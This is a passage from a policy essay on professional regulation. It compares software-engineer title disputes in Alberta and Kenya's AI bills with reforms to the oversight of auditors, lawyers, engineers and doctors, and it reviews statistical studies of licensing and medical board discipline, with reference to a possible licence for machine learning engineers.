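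The regulators replied that companies could hire anyone at any salary, but that people who called themselves engineers must be accountable for their work. APEGA's *Engineering is a regulated profession for a reason* (2022) compares an unlicensed designer of a pacemaker or self-driving car to an unlicensed surgeon, and argues that handing more decisions to AI makes regulation more necessary. It adds that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had changed its job titles in Alberta. The regulator therefore got at least one leading AI developer to comply, but only by changing job titles.

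Jobber's chief executive threatened to move the company out of Alberta. APEGA asked a court to stop Jobber and iStock, a stock-image business owned by Getty Images, from using the title. Justice John Little refused on 9 November 2023. *Engineers Canada wants Alberta to reconsider change to rules around 'engineer' title*, a Canadian Press report in iNFOnews, says he held that nobody owns the title "software engineer" if its users do not imply that APEGA has licensed them. The provincial government had introduced a bill that week to let anyone use it, and the change came into force on 7 December.

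APEGA appealed the next day. It accepted that the new law had settled the status of "software engineer" but wanted a ruling on other titles, such as "data engineer". The Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot in 2024 because the evidence covered only "software engineer" and the minister could exempt more titles by regulation (Mondaq, *Eye On Regulation*, 2024). APEGA (2024) said it planned no further legal action and that "software engineer" remained the only exempt title. The title "machine learning engineer" was therefore still open to dispute.

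APEGA's safety argument was stronger than its legal case. Pacemakers and self-driving cars are dangerous because of how people design them, and a company that relabels its engineers as developers can keep designing them the same way. The rule could at most have stopped the public from mistaking an unlicensed programmer for a licensed engineer. The judge saw no clear breach that might harm the public.

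Fourteen months after the letter, an alliance of companies and the provincial government had taken away part of a professional body's legal power. The same alliance did not form everywhere. *Engineering regulators stand firm as 'software engineer' spat* (Snyder, 2024) reports that Ontario's regulator had given a Toronto company 15 days to remove "engineer" from its website, and that the province's attorney general had no plans to change the law.

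### Kenya's bills

Kenyan legislators tried several times to license computing workers before anyone proposed a society for AI. Parliament rejected versions of an Information Communication Technology Practitioners Bill in 2016, 2018 and 2020, and passed one in June 2022. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* describes the bill, which would have required practitioners to pay a registration fee and have a degree, a diploma or training approved by a new institute's council. It covered anyone paid to use technology to collect, process or send information for others, which could include freelance bookkeepers as well as programmers.

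Supporters of the Kenyan bill said it would reduce fraud. Its opponents included the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, and the minister responsible for the sector. Opponents pointed out that many Kenyan practitioners had taught themselves, often from online videos, and would lose their work. President Uhuru Kenyatta declined to sign the bill.

The Robotics Society of Kenya made the next attempt. In a September 2023 message, its representative, Fred Sagwe, described the proposed Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society as a professional body for practitioners. He then petitioned Parliament to enact the society's draft bill, and the Speaker presented the petition to the National Assembly that November.

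Accounts of the bill's penalties differ. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* quotes a clause under which the society could grant a licence on terms a county official thought appropriate. Operating without one could bring a fine of up to 1 million shillings ($6,250 at the time), two years in prison, or both. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* found no such penalties in the bill. At least two versions seem to have circulated. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill 2023* mentions registration and licensing requirements for businesses, which suggests that the version before Parliament included them.

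A later text of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* has no licence clause. It is still dated September 2023 but cites a draft bill from 2025. The society would set and enforce industry standards together with government agencies, inspect for compliance, advise the minister and write a code of conduct for its members. Any Kenyan could join free of charge. Membership would therefore not be evidence of competence, and practitioners who disliked the code could avoid it by not joining.

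The bill also bans facial recognition in public spaces and social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), and requires risk assessments for other high-risk systems, so it combines a professional body with rules on products. But it sets no penalty for breaking those rules or failing an inspection. The only offence it creates is hiding a personal interest in a matter the society is deciding, which carries up to seven years in prison. The society's other aims include a universal basic income, chess clubs in schools and a data centre in every county.

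AI Kenya, a group that promotes data science in the country, called the bill a "severe threat to innovation". A delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce told a parliamentary committee in February 2024 that nobody had consulted the AI and robotics community during the drafting, and asked for the bill's withdrawal. Elizabeth Mutua, a university lecturer, said the bill would create new offices and taxes when Kenya needed a proper law on AI. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024), however, calls the bill a pivotal step.

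The bill never became law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* still lists it as a draft that has made no progress. Orembo's *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (2026) compares the proposed society to the bodies that regulate Kenyan engineers and accountants, and explains that the technology community feared compulsory registration would stifle innovation.

Kenya then considered Senator Karen Nyamu's bill to regulate AI systems, which had its first reading in April 2026. It would have created an AI Commissioner to register systems, audit them and investigate complaints. Fines could reach 5 million shillings, five times the figure reported for the earlier bill. The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee thought the penalties too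 harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee wanted legislation to wait for a national policy on AI.

### Resisting a licence and resisting a safety rule

Practitioners stood on both sides of these disputes. Those who wanted control over computing work mostly belonged to bodies that would run the scheme or whose members already held the licence, such as NSPE, APEGA and the Robotics Society of Kenya. Opponents would have needed a new qualification or employed people who did. Stigler's theory predicts this division, and in 1999 some members of ACM's Council suspected similar self-interest, worrying that engineering bodies saw software as a source of fees. The IEEE Computer Society fits the theory less well, since most of its members probably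 had no engineering licence and stood to gain little from one.

Much of the resistance came from companies. In Alberta they wrote the letter and fought the lawsuit, while the programmers who used the disputed title played little visible part. A machine learning society that defended its members against a licence could expect similar help from employers, but those employers might turn against it if it supported a testing law.

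There is less evidence that computing practitioners would accept safety rules on products than that they dislike licences. ACM's task force listed government regulation among its alternatives, and Mutua wanted a proper AI law, but neither faced a particular rule that would delay their own work. Kenya's 2026 bill would have regulated systems, and the committee rejected it because of the burden on developers, much the same complaint that defeated the society. No professional body in these cases had to respond to a binding safety test for software, so the cases provide little evidence about whether engineers would help with one or obstruct it.

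The Texas and Kenyan cases suggest what would happen to a licence for machine learning engineers. A voluntary licence would probably attract as few people as the Texas one did, because AI companies can judge applicants for themselves and most states would exempt those companies' employees. A compulsory licence would face the same opposition as in Kenya, where many people had learned computing work without formal training, as many machine learning engineers have.

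ACM's technical objections also apply to machine learning, some of them with more force. An exam that took three years to update would go out of date faster in machine learning than in the software of 1999. There is no building code for large models either, but governments and companies now test them for particular dangers, which gives an approver something definite to check. ACM's 1999 motion opposed licensing "at this time", which left the Council room to change its mind if the field learned to measure safety.

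The Texas practitioners set a more useful precedent for a body that wants influence. Those who joined the board's advisory committee helped write the board's definition of their work, while ACM kept its name off a scheme it thought misleading and gave up its say in the exam. A machine learning society invited to help write a testing standard would face the same choice. It would lose more than ACM did by staying out, because new state laws require large AI developers to explain how they use industry best practices, which the society could help write.

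## Case histories from accounting, law, engineering and medicine

Unlike the computing societies, older professions have had to respond to binding rules from outside. Since 2000, governments have imposed new supervision on American auditors, American company lawyers, British Columbia's engineers and British doctors. The auditors lost the most control and the lawyers the least.

All four cases involve a scandal or a disaster, so they are a poor guide to how professions usually behave. A profession that adopts an outside standard without trouble rarely attracts a public inquiry. There is also no comparison group of similar professions that suffered the same failures and kept their old rules. The cases can show how a profession resisted or gave way, but not how often that happens or whether the new supervision made anyone safer.

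### Auditors

A company that sells shares to the American public must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has had legal power over these audits since the 1930s, but for decades it let the profession write the auditing standards and police the work. In the 1970s Congress investigated a series of corporate failures and considered legislation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, responded in 1977 with a peer review system in which each participating firm had another accounting firm examine its quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board, most of whose members came from outside the profession, oversaw the reviews. This fits DeMarzo et al.'s model, in which a self-regulating body does just enough to keep the government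 out.

The oversight board could not punish accounting firms and depended on them for money. In 2000 an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest firms, found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules against auditors owning shares in companies they audit. The SEC wanted the oversight board to check whether other firms had the same problem, but the firms' committee at the AICPA refused to pay for the work.

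Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after keeping large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and its staff later shredded Enron documents. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean report in a peer review. A reviewer checks a firm's controls and a sample of its audits, so it can miss a bad audit without being careless. But critics pointed out that none of the largest firms had ever failed a review.

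In January 2002 the accounting profession's Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself, because the SEC's chairman and the large audit firms had planned its replacement without consulting it. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines offenders. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms cannot cut off its money. Only two of its five members may be accountants.

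The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally capped fines for ordinary violations at $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm, and fines for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violations at $750,000 and $15 million. The PCAOB can also bar people and firms from auditing listed companies. The profession kept control in other areas. States still license accountants, and the AICPA still writes standards and runs peer review for audits of private companies. The Act also created a great deal of paid work for audit firms by requiring audits of large companies' internal controls.

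The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that had let the SEC remove members only for good cause. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. Ho reports in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, then forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, and invited candidates for every seat.

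The SEC named a new PCAOB board in January 2026. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired from the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2019 after forty years there (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The SEC also approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42% (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The PCAOB had brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024 (Mondaq, *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*).

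The new board has since reopened a quality control standard that the PCAOB adopted in 2024 and then delayed. At his first open meeting, Logothetis told staff to draft a request for public comment on the standard. The request would probably ask which requirements were unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In June the board proposed dropping several requirements, including one that would have made the largest audit firms bring in an outside expert to judge their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The chair also plans to change inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026), and in August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

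Enforcement may not weaken, however. In November the PCAOB created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). The SEC is also building a group for auditing cases, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) speculates that the SEC will take over as the main enforcer. That could be worse for auditors, because the SEC isn't bound by the law that keeps PCAOB investigations confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant said that firms drag out PCAOB investigations to delay publicity.

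Atkins has said the budget cut was meant to avoid excessive burdens on business. Crediting the accounting profession with these changes would be a guess, since much of the pressure came from politicians who wanted a smaller regulator. But the profession may recover some of the freedom it lost in 2002 without having to win a public argument.

### Company lawyers

After Enron's collapse, Senator John Edwards argued that if executives and accountants were breaking the law, part of the problem was that their lawyers were not doing their jobs. The Senate added a provision about lawyers to the Sarbanes-Oxley bill only hours before passing it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (2022). The provision, section 307, gave the SEC 180 days to issue minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who represent listed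 companies before the agency. Until then, state courts and state bars had handled nearly all regulation of lawyers.

Suppose a lawyer at an outside firm finds evidence that a client is inventing sales. Under the SEC's proposal of November 2002, the lawyer would first tell the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If that officer did not respond properly, the lawyer would go to the directors. If the directors also failed to act, and investors stood to lose heavily, the lawyer would have to stop representing the company, tell the SEC that the withdrawal was for professional reasons, and disown the affected filings. Lawyers called this last step "noisy withdrawal".

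The SEC's proposal drew 167 letters, many of which are summarised in the final rule, *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). The American Bar Association, New York City's bar association and a group of 77 law firms all questioned whether the SEC could override state rules on lawyers' conduct. The American Bar Association later made a similar argument in the Red Flags dispute. New York's lawyers supported reporting inside the company but objected to noisy withdrawal, as the New York City Bar Association (2023) recalls. The SEC acknowledged that most commenters on the noisy withdrawal proposal opposed it.

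In January 2003 the SEC required lawyers to report inside the company and postponed a decision on withdrawal. The SEC (2003) also proposed an alternative in which the lawyer would still withdraw, but the company would have to announce the withdrawal within two days.

The American Bar Association (2003) opposed both versions. It argued that companies would stop consulting lawyers about doubtful plans or would hide facts from them. It also warned that lawyers might resign early to avoid having to notify the SEC, just when the company most needed advice, and that a lawyer who was wrong could needlessly hurt shareholders. The association preferred to let lawyers choose whether to notify the SEC, and the SEC's new rule already allowed them to reveal a client's secrets to the SEC to prevent or repair serious financial harm.

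These objections are reasonable, but clients will press lawyers to stay silent if the rules allow it, and a duty to speak lets a lawyer tell the client that there is no choice. The association was also defending an option that its own model rules did not give. In early 2003 those rules still forbade lawyers to reveal a client's confidences even to prevent a criminal fraud, although 37 states allowed it.

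The association changed its rules that August, by 218 votes to 201, after rejecting a similar proposal the year before. The new model rules required lawyers to report violations to a company's directors and allowed them to go to the authorities if the directors did nothing, but they were binding only in states that adopted them. Supporters presented the change as better than the stricter rule the SEC was considering, according to Accounting Today's *ABA Loosens Client Confidentiality Rules* (2003). John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times (*ABA Code Targets Corporate Crimes*) that the bar was "scared to death" of noisy withdrawal.

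The SEC never adopted either version of the withdrawal rule. Its reasons may have gone beyond the bar's opposition, but the bar got the result it wanted. The rule that did pass is lenient in some ways, as Mondaq's *17 CFR Part 205 Explained* shows in its outline of the rule as it stands in 2026. A lawyer must act only on credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to think a violation reasonably likely. A company can respond by hiring, with its directors' consent, another lawyer who advises that it has an arguable defence. The SEC also dropped a requirement to keep written records of reports.

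Lee (2022), then an SEC commissioner, said in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance* that by March 2022 the SEC had not brought a case that found a breach of the reporting duty. She thought state bars lacked the money, and perhaps the expertise, to discipline lawyers for bad advice to listed companies.

Lee also said that lawyers' advice can protect other people from enforcement. In some cases the SEC knew which executive was responsible for a misleading statement, but charging that person was risky because lawyers had been involved in the decision. The SEC usually had no standard for punishing the lawyers either, so nobody was held responsible. Lee was arguing for new rules and relied on her own experience, though that included voting on hundreds of cases. An engineer's signature on a safety test could protect an AI company's executives in the same way, if a regulator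 or court accepted that they had relied on it in good faith.

### British Columbia's engineers

The government of British Columbia gave professionals more responsibility because it wanted less regulation. In 2001 and 2002 it began to reduce the rules on forestry, mining and other resource industries, and it later employed far fewer specialists. Under the system it called professional reliance, officials set a goal, such as protecting a stream from pollution, and a professional hired by the company decided how to meet it. Officials then checked the results. Although companies chose and paid these experts, supporters argued that a second review by officials was a waste of effort because government and industry experts belonged to the same professional bodies and followed the same codes.

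On 4 August 2014 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine, releasing roughly 25 million cubic metres of water and waste into nearby creeks and lakes. Nobody died. A panel of three experts found that the dam's designers had not allowed for a weak layer of soil beneath it, and concluded that more government inspections would not have prevented the collapse. The disaster is therefore weak evidence that professional reliance was at fault. However, the engineers' regulator took about seven years to finish disciplining three engineers over the dam, which shows how slowly a professional body can act.

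The Mount Polley dam failure still damaged public confidence. The province's ombudsperson and auditor general had also found gaps in the rules on streams and mines. In October 2017 the government ordered a review. Haddock (2018), in *Final Report of the Review of Professional Reliance in Natural Resource Decision-Making*, examined the five professional bodies whose members did this work, which covered engineers and geoscientists, foresters, biologists, agrologists, and technicians. The review received more than 4,600 submissions, including 1,802 survey responses from professionals.

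Haddock thought government oversight of the five professional bodies was inadequate, because they dealt with four ministries and none had expertise in governing professions. He found mixed results across industries. The rules on reporting greenhouse gases dealt with conflicts of interest very well. The worst rules covered forestry and streamside land, where the law restricted officials' power to intervene. Haddock did not assess how well individual professionals had done their work, so he could not say whether relying on them had led to worse decisions.

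Casey's *Best Practices of Professional Organizations* (2018), which Haddock attached to his report, also includes recommendations on government oversight, public participation and a duty to report colleagues' bad practice.

Gelowitz (2018), in *Professional Foresters respond to government review on professional reliance*, wrote as head of the foresters' body that it could support some of the review's recommendations but found others troubling. She noted that the review's own audits found all five professional bodies in compliance with their legislation, though that may only show that the legislation required too little of them. Companies objected more strongly. The Business Council of British Columbia stated its main complaint in the title of its response, *Professional Reliance Review Report Provides Solutions Looking for a Problem* (2018).

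Haddock made 121 recommendations, and the government accepted the two on professional governance (Government of British Columbia, *Additional Information on Professional Reliance in Natural Resources*). The legislature passed the Professional Governance Act that autumn (Government of British Columbia, *Professional Reliance in the Natural Resources*). Both the Act and the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance resulted from those two recommendations, according to the office's *Reference materials*. The professional bodies still admit and discipline their own members, but a government superintendent now oversees them and can investigate how they do it.

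The Act also lets the professional bodies regulate firms, as Haddock had recommended. Since 2021 the engineers' regulator has required firms that practise engineering in the province to hold a permit and keep a plan for managing the quality of their work. Before then it could discipline an engineer who signed a poor design but had no general power over an employer who had given the engineer too little time.

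### British doctors

Britain's General Medical Council has kept the register of doctors since 1858, and doctors it strikes off can no longer practise. For most of the council's history, doctors held nearly all its seats.

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed patients with injections of diamorphine, the medical name for heroin. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later estimated that he had killed about 250 people. The General Medical Council (GMC) had a chance to stop him in 1976, when a court convicted him of forging prescriptions for pethidine, an opioid he was taking himself, but it let him go on practising with a warning letter.

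Smith's December 2004 report on the regulation of doctors criticised the GMC for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. She thought members elected by doctors would tend to see themselves as representing doctors, and recommended that they no longer be a majority. The GMC had already begun to change after an earlier scandal over children's heart surgery in Bristol, so the Shipman case explains only part of the growth in lay (non-doctor) members.

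| From | Council members | Lay members | Lay share | How most doctors gained seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2003 | 104 | 25 | 24% | Election by other doctors |
| July 2003 | 35 | 14 | 40% | Election by other doctors |
| 2009 | 24 | 12 | 50% | Appointment |
| 2013 | 12 | 6 | 50% | Appointment |

Replacing elections with appointments may have mattered as much as adding more lay seats, because doctors who need their colleagues' votes have a reason to be lenient with them.

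Until 2008, a General Medical Council (GMC) panel had to be sure that an allegation against a doctor was true, as a criminal court must be. Since then, it has only had to find the allegation more likely than not. A panel that thought there was an 80% chance that a doctor had falsified a patient's records would have cleared the doctor under the old standard, but must now find the allegation proved. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union and professional association, opposed the change.

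Smith also wanted a separate body to judge the cases that the GMC investigated. Parliament provided for one in 2008, but the government dropped the plan in 2010, mainly because of the cost. In 2012 the GMC set up its own tribunal service, which was more independent of its investigators. The hearings have therefore stayed within the doctors' own regulator, though an outside authority has been able to challenge lenient decisions in court since 2003. Since December 2012 doctors have also had to show, normally every five years, that they are still fit to practise.

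Shipman was an odd case on which to base such broad reforms, because his patients liked him and he would probably have passed a five-yearly check. Smith also recommended closer control of dangerous drugs and independent checks on death certificates, which deal more directly with what he did.

A later case shows the danger of focusing on individuals. A jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. A tribunal suspended her, and in January 2018 the GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off. Many doctors protested that the hospital had been short of staff and that its computer system had failed that day. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August. The GMC, by then reformed, had sought a harsher penalty than its own tribunal thought right, and it had no power over the hospital's failings.

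### Comparing the four

| Condition | US auditors | US company lawyers | British Columbia's engineers | British doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls discipline now | PCAOB for listed companies, states and the AICPA for the rest | State courts and bars, with an SEC rule it had not enforced by 2022 | Their own body, under a superintendent | The GMC, with half its council lay |
| Can the body stop someone practising? | States can, and the PCAOB can for listed companies | State courts can | Yes | Yes |
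| Who bears the harm | Investors | Investors | The public and the environment | Patients |
| Could an outsider take over? | Yes, the SEC already had the power | Only in part, because states supervise lawyers | Hardly, after cuts in expert staff | Parliament could change the GMC, but judging medicine takes doctors |
| Who employs or hires members | A few large firms, which companies hire | Companies and law firms | Often the companies under regulation | Mostly the National Health Service |

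The threat of a government takeover fits the outcomes best. Congress could replace the accountants' oversight board because the SEC had authority over audits and the board had just dissolved itself. The SEC had much less scope to replace state courts as the supervisor of lawyers, who could also argue that confidentiality helped the public. In British Columbia and Britain, governments changed who supervised or sat on the professional bodies but left most technical judgement to those bodies.

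These cases provide very little evidence about a profession's power to stop work, which is where machine learning engineers differ most from the other four professions. Auditors, lawyers, engineers and doctors all had licences, so the cases include no unlicensed profession for comparison. None of them fought these reforms by refusing to work or to sign. They wrote letters, lobbied and sometimes proposed a milder rule of their own, which unlicensed machine learning engineers could also do.

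A professional body can discipline its members even when most of them share an employer. Most British doctors work for the NHS, but the General Medical Council has legal powers and its own income, and it can punish doctors without the NHS's permission. An AI profession whose members worked for four or five companies could have a strong disciplinary body if a law gave it similar powers.

Regulators have also shifted some attention from individual professionals to their firms. The PCAOB registers and inspects audit firms, British Columbia requires firms to hold permits, and Lee suggested that law firms might need quality controls like those of auditors. A firm decides how much time a professional has, whom else the professional can consult and whether the professional loses a client by refusing.

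For AI, the nearest equivalent to professional reliance would be a law letting developers choose the experts who decide whether a model is safe enough. Haddock's findings suggest keeping officials who can question those experts and have the legal power to overrule them. A government could also register the firms that audit AI developers, as the PCAOB does in accounting, without first licensing machine learning engineers. The regulator overseeing those firms would need protection from politics as well as from the industry, because the SEC replaced the PCAOB's chair and cut its budget even though a compulsory fee funds the PCAOB.

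## Statistical studies of licensing, discipline and voluntary codes

Some researchers have followed many states, practitioners or companies at once, which gives them the comparison groups that case histories lack. Their subjects include midwives, doctors, builders, financial advisers and chemical plants, but not machine learning engineers, who have no public disciplinary record.

### Licensing and the quality of work

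The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. Most American women then gave birth at home, in the sole care of a doctor or a midwife, and many midwives had no formal training. States began to require licences for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences in timing to test whether maternal deaths fell by more in states that introduced licensing than they fell elsewhere in the same years. The data are 1,296 yearly death counts, one for each state and year with data, and they cover 18 states both before and after the law changed.

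Maternal deaths fell about 7% to 8% more where midwives needed a licence. Since midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War, a 7.3% fall among all mothers would mean a fall of about 18% among the mothers they attended (7.3% divided by 40%). Deaths from causes that midwives could not have influenced, such as tetanus and blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall in the same way, so better general hygiene probably doesn't explain the result. The effect was larger in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

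Maternal deaths fell by about 5% even in states with undemanding entry requirements, where a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and a reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school may have done better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

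Public health officials and doctors pushed for these rules. Midwives did not write them, and many were Black or foreign-born and had little political power. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, although studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. The laws are therefore better evidence about safety rules imposed from outside a profession than about self-regulation, even though some of the people who imposed them competed with midwives.

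The study's main weakness is its old data. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid childbirth deaths under other causes, although Anderson and colleagues found no rise in those causes after licensing. The size of the effect is also a little surprising. By 1935 midwives attended only about one birth in eight, yet the researchers estimate a 6% fall in deaths among all mothers for the years after 1919. To produce that fall at one birth in eight, deaths among the midwives' own patients would have had to drop by almost half.

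A modern study of midwives found that licensing had much less effect on health. Kiser (2024) used American birth records from 1989 to 2021 to examine states that began licensing midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, but there was little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave women more choice, whereas the early laws restricted who could attend a birth. The change mattered most for low-risk pregnancies, where bad outcomes are rare, so an effect on health would be hard to detect.

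Most studies of ordinary services find that stricter licensing raises prices without improving quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) used data on more than a million requests for work such as plumbing and painting on an American website. Customers saw each professional's price, reviews and, if the website had checked it, a badge showing a licence. The check typically took about six days, and the delay was close to random, so the study could compare the same professional before and after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, but a first review did. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of customers named a licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

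Farronato and colleagues also scored how strict each state's rules were for 18 occupations, using fees, exams, minimum age and required experience. One standard deviation in strictness is roughly the difference between Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who pay $206 and pass two exams, and Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, who also need five years' experience. An increase of that size was associated with prices 3.2% higher for completed jobs, and about 21% higher for jobs expected to cost more than $1,000. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the website again where rules were stricter.

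The study's weakness is its measure of quality. A customer can rate a tidy bathroom but may not notice wiring that will start a fire in ten years, and neighbours harmed by that fire don't review the job. A difference in rare accidents would not show up either. Suppose, with invented figures, that strict licensing halved serious accidents from 1 in 10,000 jobs to 1 in 20,000. The study had about 120,000 completed jobs with reviews. If half were in states with strict licensing, we would expect three accidents there and six elsewhere, and chance could easily produce that gap.

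Older studies had similar results to Farronato's. In research summarised by Anderson and colleagues, US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with strict licensing for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, while basic dental work cost more. Farronato and colleagues list similar results for electricians, contractors and accountants, and note that some studies of teachers found gains, mainly in high-income areas. But most of these studies compare stricter with looser licensing, while the midwifery study compares licensing with none. A first rule that removes the most dangerous practices may do more good than later rules that add another exam.

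A licence for machine learning engineers would also be the first in its field. But the engineers who would need one for safety reasons work on systems where serious harm is rare, many people share responsibility, and strangers may bear the damage. The midwifery study depended on more frequent harm and clearer responsibility, since about one birth in 150 killed the mother and one attendant was responsible for each birth.

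### How often professions discipline their members

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. Harris and Byhoff (2016), in *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards*, counted the actions that boards reported to a national database between 2010 and 2014. Fierce Healthcare reports that there were 21,647, of which 5,137 were revocations, suspensions or surrenders of a licence. Boards disciplined about 4 doctors in every 1,000 each year, but the rate in Delaware was nearly four times the rate in Massachusetts. These are some of the figures that AuntMinnie's *States vary in punishment for wayward physicians* reproduces:

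| State | All actions per 1,000 doctors a year | Major actions per 1,000 doctors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 7.93 | 2.71 |
| Ohio | 7.57 | 1.27 |
| All states | 3.75 | 1.15 |
| Pennsylvania | 2.34 | 1.53 |
| Massachusetts | 2.13 | 0.96 |

Ohio's medical board acted three times as often as Pennsylvania's but took fewer major actions, so it is hard to say which is stricter. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers found no correlation between states' rates of major and minor actions, and no significant link with the malpractice climate.

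A low rate of disciplinary action can mean that doctors behave well or that the board protects them. Suppose two states each have 10,000 doctors, with 40 dangerous doctors in one and 300 in the other. If each board punishes 30 of its state's dangerous doctors, both report 3 actions per 1,000 doctors. Harris told Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* that nobody knows the "right" rate.

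In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, the consumer group Public Citizen assumes that doctors in one state are no worse than those in another, and so attributes all the differences in discipline rates to the boards. This assumption is plausible for large states but is not evidence, and patients in some states may complain more.

A better approach is to look for misconduct that someone other than the board has found. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians Reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank for Sexual Misconduct, 2003–2013* examined doctors who, because of sexual misconduct, had their work restricted by a hospital or had a malpractice payment against them. Boards had not disciplined about two thirds of them for it. Some of these cases may have been weak, since a payment is not a finding of guilt. Even so, a hospital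 that bars a doctor for a month or more has usually seen something serious. The study also missed any misconduct that nobody reported.

Changes over time also suggest that discipline rates depend more on boards than on doctors' conduct. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) quotes figures from the boards' national federation showing that rates rose eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. Boards gained money, staff and non-doctor members in those years, and misconduct is unlikely to have risen as much.

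To find out which of those changes mattered, Law and Hansen matched each board's features in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003 with its disciplinary record, which let them compare each board with itself as its make-up changed. Boards with more members, more staff and more independence from state government disciplined doctors more often. The share of members from outside the profession made no detectable difference. Counting disciplinary actions doesn't show whether they were deserved, however, and the study has only four observations of each board.

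This study also had little chance of finding an effect of outside members. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher 2024) reports a survey of state laws that found only one medical board, Rhode Island's, without a majority of medical professionals. If boards were much the same in the 1990s, Law and Hansen were comparing boards where outsiders had a few seats with boards where they had a few more. Their result does not show what effect an outside majority would have.

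McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*, take a different view of outsiders, listing non-physician members, along with adequate budgets and staffing, among the features that go with more severe discipline. The disagreement may arise because Law and Hansen mainly studied total discipline, of which severe penalties are a small part. Both agree about resources. In a Texas case McIntosh and colleagues describe, the board let a neurologist accused of molesting at least 17 patients keep a restricted licence. Its former president said the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid a costly appeal.

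Their other main example shows how a serious failure can be missing from the statistics. In 2010 a nurse told the Michigan board that Farid Fata, a cancer doctor, was giving patients drugs they did not need. A year later she received a letter saying the state had found no wrongdoing, so the board's record on Fata looked the same as its record on an honest doctor. Fata went on treating people who did not have cancer until 2013, when his office manager filed a lawsuit and federal investigators closed the practice.

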